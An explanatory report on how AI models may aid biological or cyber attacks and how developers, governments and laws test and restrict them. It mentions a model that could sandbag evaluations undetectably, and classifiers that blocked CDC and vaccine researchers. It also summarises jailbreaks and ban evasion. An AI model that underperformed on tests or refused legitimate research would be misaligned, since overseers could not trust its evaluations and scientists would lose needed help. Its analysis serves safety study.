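They looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original records credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which made the hands-on part look very hard. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29 (41%),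 rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

The 41% success rate may be too high for beginners in general, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the others. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed, so better advice would not have removed the practical difficulty. But many of the failures happened on the computer, where a better model could have prevented them.

AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, a task that biologists usually learn from a mentor, and it often gave wrong answers about which DNA to use. This fits poorly with the argument that hands-on skill is the main barrier, because AI should then have helped most with the computer work and least at the bench. More than half of the people without AI also learned to grow cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some of this skill is apparently easier to show than to describe, and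 people can learn it from videos.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about beginners and bad advice held up much better. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants could not reliably tell which answers were wrong. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

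The trial also does not weaken her argument about teams and organisations, because it did not test large-scale production or delivery. The history she describes is most relevant to those stages, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

### Would newer models help more?

Developers can train a model to give fewer wrong answers, though they can't do much about a beginner's poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues say models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find more uplift.

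That is plausible, but high test scores have been a poor guide before. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's participants could use o3, but it did not enable them to complete the core tasks.

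The tests have since become harder to interpret. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions no longer distinguish between models. Most of the recent improvement came on difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real risks. Those are the right tasks to watch, although answering a question about an experiment is still different from doing it.

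There is already good evidence that AI helps a lot with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study in which, on eight sets of biology tasks, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but hardly any of their participants had much experience.

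Another comparison suggests that beginners get only part of the help a model can give. Hindustan Times reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems. Experts scored 22% on average and beginners with AI scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. The beginners may not have used the same models, which could explain some of the gap. They probably also asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers. An AI agent that works through a problem without relying on a beginner's questions might avoid some of these mistakes.

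Laboratory robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. In one experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, a model wrote the instructions for a robot that assembles DNA. The instructions contained errors at first, and people showed the model the error messages until it had fixed them. The robot then completed the procedure in all three attempts. This is the best direct evidence against the idea that tacit skill will always be a barrier, but it covers one routine procedure in a well-equipped laboratory. Anyone using such a robot still needs to get one, supply it and notice when something goes wrong.

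Repeating the big trial with newer models would settle more than any of these comparisons. But according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions and is out of date as soon as the next model appears. The article describes a proposal to record exactly where participants succeed and fail, then test each new model cheaply on those points. Rodriguez and colleagues' work on the DNA task is a small example of how this could be done.

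Even a large uplift would not make attacks likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that much of the risk depends on things other than beginners' laboratory skills.

### What developers and outside experts say about newer models

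Developers publish judgements of how dangerous their models are, and these have become less reassuring. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons.

By September 2026, Anthropic had similar doubts about how much its models could help skilled people. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can't give the same assurance about today's models, which can help with many complex scientific tasks. It therefore released recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use questions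 in biology.

Anthropic has said that its tests no longer rule out such uplift from its models, but not that the models provide it. The company is also interpreting its own tests.

Several groups outside the AI developers have studied narrower questions. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria. In the same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with an especially difficult laboratory stage. These findings concern the quality of the advice and don't show that a beginner could follow it.

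Experts who try to get dangerous answers out of models (red-teaming) have been more alarmed. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which the Stanford microbiologist David Relman describes testing a chatbot that offered dangerous suggestions he hadn't asked for. He thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, told the newspaper that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, and other researchers confirmed his findings.

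Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. But collecting scattered public information and fitting it to one person's plan is still a form of help. Nobody has shown that the companies are wrong about real-world harm. Relman and Esvelt could recognise a good answer and could have done much of the work without AI, so their experience indicates what the models will discuss but little about what a beginner could do with the answers.

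Some developers run small trials with people before they release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one such trial. Beginners wrote plans for making a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Reviewers checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The trial involved no laboratory work.

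The sample was small, one participant's result was very unusual, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. An inconclusive comparison between two models can't establish this, because both might help a great deal and about equally. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for measuring only what Beam would add to the tools already available, but it leaves out any risk that earlier models had added.

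### Biological design models

All of this evidence concerns chatbots, or agents built on the same models. Biological design models are a different kind of AI, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures to propose new ones. A chatbot mostly explains and combines what people have already written, but a design model can suggest something that does not exist in nature.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs produced viruses that killed their target bacteria. Richard Moulange, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about AI and biological risks, said they worked better than the best natural viruses of this kind scientists had found. He also pointed out that this is a very narrow area of biology. Viruses that infect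 bacteria are small and relatively simple, and they don't infect people.

SFist reports that Brian Hie, the Stanford researcher who used Evo to design one of these viruses, told the New York Times that newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that may help fight cancer, but that they could also create new toxins.

Design models and chatbots help different people. Someone who can't assemble DNA correctly from a known sequence gains nothing from a better sequence. Scientists with a good laboratory might gain a lot, because they can build many designs and test which ones work. So chatbots may increase the number of people who can make a known weapon, while design models may increase the harm that a few experts could do. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, considers lower barriers the more immediate risk and AI-assisted design a longer-term one.

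Design models are also harder to regulate by size. *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a fairly small model can design new viruses or toxins if its developers train it further on good biological data, so a rule that applied only to the largest AI systems would miss it. Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of training for this reason.

People are starting to use the two kinds of AI together. A general-purpose model can write the software around a design model, run it and interpret the results, so the user needs less computing expertise. In one case Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a researcher used Claude to build a system for designing molecules based on toxins.

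### Reported cases

That researcher's project was one of five that Anthropic described in September 2026 as uses of its models that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services, and some had links to state or military institutions. They got access by disguising their location or going through resellers. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries.

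Anthropic says it does not claim that these scientists intended harm. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz refers to "several potential plots", a stronger description than Anthropic's own, but he also reports that the company could not determine the purpose of the research. It is therefore unclear whether any of the five cases counts as misuse.

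The amount of help varied widely. In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the dangerous part of the work on its better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these provided mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and experimental design. This would save an expert a lot of time, but an expert could have written it without AI.

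The safeguards did less to stop banned users from returning. Anthropic banned the accounts behind one reseller platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform to use other companies' models for questions Claude would refuse.

Outsiders can't check these accounts because Anthropic has withheld the necessary details. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases look less typical against that background. The results also suggest that experts in well-equipped laboratories find the models useful, which the trial with beginners could not show.

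In the other widely reported case, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of ordinary ChatGPT users had asked the chatbot how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the investigation. OpenAI had classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards, but lowered the rating that autumn. Employees kept finding problematic answers, including step-by-step guides that they said even high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) raises the question of whether the company should also have told the police.

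CybersecAsia calls the answers workable, but nobody has publicly reported that a user made anything with them. A guide can be clear enough for a student to follow and still be wrong, as participants in the laboratory trial often discovered. Some of the users were probably curious or testing the chatbot. However, the report suggests that the safeguards failed repeatedly on plain requests, which are the easiest kind to recognise.

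The scientists in Anthropic's cases were much harder to deal with. Two of the five projects involved toxins, and the classifier let most of that work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The same research might lead to a painkiller or a poison, and Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such areas. It also concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is tiered access, in which the company first verifies who the user is.

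Machine unlearning would not solve this problem, because it can't distinguish between users. A model that had lost its knowledge of toxins would be as useless to someone developing a painkiller as to a poisoner. The model's developer could still help approved researchers by keeping an unaltered copy for them.

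## How is a model tested for dangerous uses before release?

A developer can restrict a dangerous ability only if it knows the model has it. The large developers follow roughly the same steps to find such abilities. They describe a threat, set a threshold, test what the model can do without safeguards, test the safeguards, let some outsiders test the model, and decide whether to release it. Governments now do some of the outside testing and have begun to legislate on the other steps, but the developer still sets the threshold and usually decides whether to release the model.

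### Threat models and thresholds

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they would try to do, and what they lack that an AI model could supply. In biology, one threat model is a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known weapon. Another is a team of experts trying to develop a new one. The two cases need different tests because an AI model that helps the beginner a lot may not help the experts at all.

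A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to relax them once a valuable model is ready to sell.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

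OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets the first if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

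Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. This is close to OpenAI's High level. CB-2 concerns developing new weapons, which takes rare expertise and judgement.

No test directly measures whether a model's help is "meaningful" or "significant", so each developer has to decide which results would count as either. Two careful teams could interpret the same results differently.

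### Testing what the model can do

Developers run these tests with the safeguards removed or reduced, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The tests include automated question sets, simulated attacks, trials with human participants, and sessions in which specialists work with the model.

OpenAI used several of these to test its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model develops attacks on known software flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it again found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the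 Critical threshold.

### Why a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon. A model that fails with a small amount of computing power may get further with more, as models did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks.

A test can also miss a dangerous ability because it includes too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so a test with 50 attempts would probably find nothing. Testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A malicious user with automated tools might make thousands. The same arithmetic applies to tests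 of safeguards, where a success is a jailbreak that works.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers told it to. This finding covers only what Astra can do when instructed, and in OpenAI's other tests it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Even so, a low score from a model like Astra is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the same score from an older model that would be worse at hiding it.

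Developers partly allow for this by asking whether they can rule out a dangerous ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Less than a month later, it concluded that the model had them.

A positive result can also mislead, because passing the test may be much easier than causing harm. For instance, models' high virology scores were a poor predictor of how the beginners in the laboratory trial would do with AI.

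### Testing the safeguards

The developer then adds the safeguards it plans to use and has testers try to get past them. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate safety classifiers to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. It also retries jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds to check that they now fail.

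A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so testers also measure how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic gave its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of 61 harmful cyber requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and ran each of them ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6% of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones.

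These figures can't show whether Astra is safer than Haiku because OpenAI tested with jailbreaks, while Anthropic tested with requests that broke its usage rules. Refusal rates also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A developer can compare its own models on the same test, but outsiders would need a shared test to compare companies. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

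### Release decisions in 2026

| Threshold | Models the developer has placed there |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Several since February 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026), Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) |
| Anthropic CB-2 | None of the three models above |

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it announced the rating and said the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released Astra two days later, but at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

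Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5 was less clear-cut. The company treats the model as CB-1 and found that it does not reach CB-2, but gave it broader safeguards than other CB-1 models, which also limit access to dual-use biology research. This seems sensible, since a model's abilities don't suddenly become dangerous when they cross a company's threshold.

Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that they are weaker than Opus 5.5, so if Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, they don't either. For Haiku, it used only automated tests in this area, without human experts or participants. Relying on the judgment about Opus 5.5 saves a lot of work, but if that judgment is wrong, Anthropic may have misjudged the smaller models too. A model that is weaker overall can also be better at some tasks. On one part of one biology test, Haiku did better than the larger Opus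 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it had trouble using its predictions.

### What government testers do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

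The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release, with their developers' agreement. It checks them for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. In 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

Neither body sells AI models, so neither profits from a lenient result. But a developer can decline to hand over a model, and neither body can block a release on its own authority. The American centre is also more independent of the companies than of the US government, which wants them to succeed. Some of its other tasks could conflict with testing. It is the industry's main point of contact in the government, and NIST expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It has renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the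 Trump administration's priorities.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route for government testing. It directs officials to develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, and it sets up no equivalent tests for biology or chemistry.

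The White House finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive", but the public cannot know what the reviewers found.

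It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that while officials were developing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted launch. She accepts that pre-release review is reasonable, but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger it. She cites export-control rules for encryption, which have long stated which key lengths they cover while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Her example is good evidence that security doesn't require the whole framework to be confidential.

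Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes a more sceptical view, arguing that the reviews mainly give the government early notice of new abilities it might want for its own cyber operations and defences. On this view, they have little to do with certifying models as safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. If so, the fact that a model has been through review is poor evidence that it is safe for the public.

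### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest testing powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so its evaluation may come only after people are using the model.

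US state laws mostly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies these as common ground between California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, these developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

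New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, while the EU can fine developers up to 3%. New York has also opened a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. The centre's usefulness will depend on how much access developers give it.

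Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits. Tam explains in *United States* that the audits will be annual and begin in 2028.

### Should developers grade their own models?

The company that profits from releasing a model also decides what would make the model too dangerous to release and judges whether it has reached that point. OpenAI's decision to lower GPT-5's biological risk rating and Reflection's reassuring verdict on Beam after an inconclusive trial are reasons to worry about this arrangement.

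OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence on the other side, since the company gave its own model the most serious rating, Critical, and accepted delays. But a Critical rating may also help the company by advertising the model's cyber skills. Outsiders can rarely tell a careful rating from a careless one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

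An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. But a compliance audit takes the company's safety framework as given. If the framework sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities too high, the company could release a dangerous model and still pass the audit.

Under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, each company is to hire its own external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The audits are also a weak check on misuse, because the controls the article describes are mainly meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which concerns misalignment more than misuse.

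Three bills before the US Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the draft SAFE AI Act the toughest (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both it and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

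Embedded evaluators would answer the objection much better than auditors, especially if they worked to the government's standards. They could watch how hard a company tried to bring out a dangerous ability, which is what an outsider most needs to know when a test finds nothing. But they would need the technical skill to notice a half-hearted test and enough independence to report it.

Government control can also involve secrecy, as it did with the June order. If officials keep their standards and results private, the public will have to trust their judgement instead of the company's. De Mooy's case for published thresholds therefore applies to embedded evaluators too. None of the three bills has become law. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers will probably have released several more generations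 of models.

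## What stops a malicious user once a model is available?

After release, a developer relies on several layers of protection. The model refuses some requests, a safety classifier blocks others, and staff ban users they catch misusing it. The developer can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for verified users, and must guard the weights against theft. Together these layers probably stop most casual attempts, but a patient or well-disguised user may get through. Some of the most dependable defences are independent of AI and protect a waterworks or a DNA supplier whichever model the attacker uses.

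### Refusals

Refusal training is the simplest layer because it needs no system outside the model. It fails when a harmful request looks harmless or when someone finds a jailbreak. Researchers at Cisco tried to get information about biological weapons out of 15 models from five developers. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, they succeeded in 8% to 88% of attempts, depending on the model. With ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they needed at most five turns of conversation.

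The wide range suggests that some developers' safeguards are much better than others'. Even at 8%, the safeguards can't be relied on, because a user who fails can try again. The figures also don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Safety classifiers provide a second check. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests, a classifier caught 99%, and the two failed independently, only one in a thousand would get through. But a request disguised as vaccine research might well fool both.

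Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5. They block clearly harmful requests, such as those to build an attack from several software flaws, and ambiguous ones, such as those to find flaws, which both attackers and defenders need to do. They also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

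The margin is useful because many jailbreaks are narrow. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will probably reach only the margin, where the answers can do little harm. Anthropic is more concerned about jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and most concerned about universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviours.

When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model, so a programmer still gets an answer but an attacker gets only the weaker model's help.

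In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's classifiers and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. This led to a US government order and a temporary suspension of the model. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the classifiers' safety margin. Its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts routine programming more often.

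That figure covers one known technique, so it's weak evidence about the next one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic and several other companies are therefore drafting a scale for deciding which jailbreaks are urgent. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is close to uplift, and according to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on it.

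### The cost of false alarms

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked requests would be malicious.

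A developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less strict, but the classifier will then miss more attacks. Better training can reduce both kinds of error. Fable 5 at first blocked almost every biology question, so Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In the invented example, an 85% cut in false alarms would leave about 15,000 wrongly blocked requests.

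People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how many of those requests get through, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

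The number of false alarms can also fall because the developer changes what it permits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the newer model is allowed to look for software flaws, though still not to develop ways to exploit them.

Classifiers sometimes wrongly block people who are working to prevent disease. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen. Digital Trends writes that the restrictions "reportedly interfered" with this work, and The Next Web writes that they blocked the researchers, but both articles summarise the same Wall Street Journal investigation. It is unclear how much the restrictions delayed the work.

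In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes first-hand a similar problem with research on a Lassa fever vaccine that Nigeria's government had asked researchers to develop. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

The Next Web calls this balancing act "structural, not solvable". That is too pessimistic about everyday questions, since a better classifier can learn to allow a patient's question about a blood test. The claim is more convincing for professional research, where the request alone may not reveal the user's intent, as Anthropic found in its toxin cases.

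### Watching and banning accounts

Account monitoring looks for patterns over many requests, which helps against persistent users. If each attempt to get past a classifier independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 69 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Banning the account after ten attempts cuts that to about 10%, unless the person opens another account.

A single blocked request is a poor reason for a ban, because almost all blocked requests in the invented example come from innocent users. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but a virologist may set off the classifier every working day. Developers therefore also consider who the user appears to be. According to NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected state links, deliberate concealment or both in all five of its biology cases. A malicious user who showed neither sign would be harder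 to spot.

Monitoring can also reveal kinds of misuse that the developer hadn't seen before. Anthropic found attempts to use Claude to write software for designing conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones. Volz reports three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

Banned users can return, as the operator of the reseller platform did within days. Monitoring depends on records, which some business customers don't want the developer to keep. Anthropic plans to let these customers store the records in cloud systems they control, which would protect their privacy while still allowing checks for misuse.

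### Tiered access

If tiered access works, a developer can keep strict safeguards for the general public without stopping verified defenders and scientists from doing their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed tiered access furthest in cybersecurity.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, including power and water organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, the company estimates that a major attack could affect more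 than 100 million people.

Other organisations and individuals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the programme started alongside Opus 4.7, a model whose cyber skills Anthropic had tried to reduce during training. It has had three tiers since October 2026.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red.

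| Scheme | Who qualifies | Main checks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations responsible for important software | Anthropic's security requirements | Use of Mythos models to find and repair flaws |
| Cyber Verification Program: Defense | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity or business check | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking of flaws |
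| Cyber Verification Program: Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, stronger security controls | Authorised simulated attacks |
| Cyber Verification Program: Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Detailed review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
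| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals from Astra |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts only original, physical documents, which the identity company Persona processes. Organisations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. For the Red Team tier, they need further evidence, such as an accreditation or testers with professional certificates.

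OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and to have a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. It doesn't accept keys stored only on a phone or in a password manager, because people can copy or synchronise them. The hardware key makes it much harder for an attacker to take over an approved account with a stolen password.

These checks establish who a person is, and the higher tiers also examine whether an organisation really does this kind of work. They can't rule out a dishonest employee or someone who turns malicious after approval. Organisations also vouch for some of their own precautions, such as background checks on staff. But a user who has shown a passport or applied through an employer is easier to trace, which should deter some people.

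The schemes limit the damage in other ways. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* forbids physical damage, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. It also requires most participants to let the company keep records, so that it can continue to monitor them after approval. The easiest tier to enter, for which the company aims to give a decision within two days, does not allow users to develop attacks.

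Verification can also fail. OpenAI admitted a technical error in its checks for Daybreak Blue and removed access from the affected individual accounts, whose owners had to apply again. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, so legitimate researchers there have to work under the standard safeguards.

Biologists have had to wait longer for such access. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biology and chemistry researchers would have to use its Opus models for now, although it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists. That programme now offers verified professionals its Mythos models with more permissive biology safeguards. It would have suited the CDC researchers well, since a public-health agency is easy to identify.

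### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes all of these controls, so every other layer depends on protecting them.

Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels for this purpose in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal groups and insiders
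4. the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

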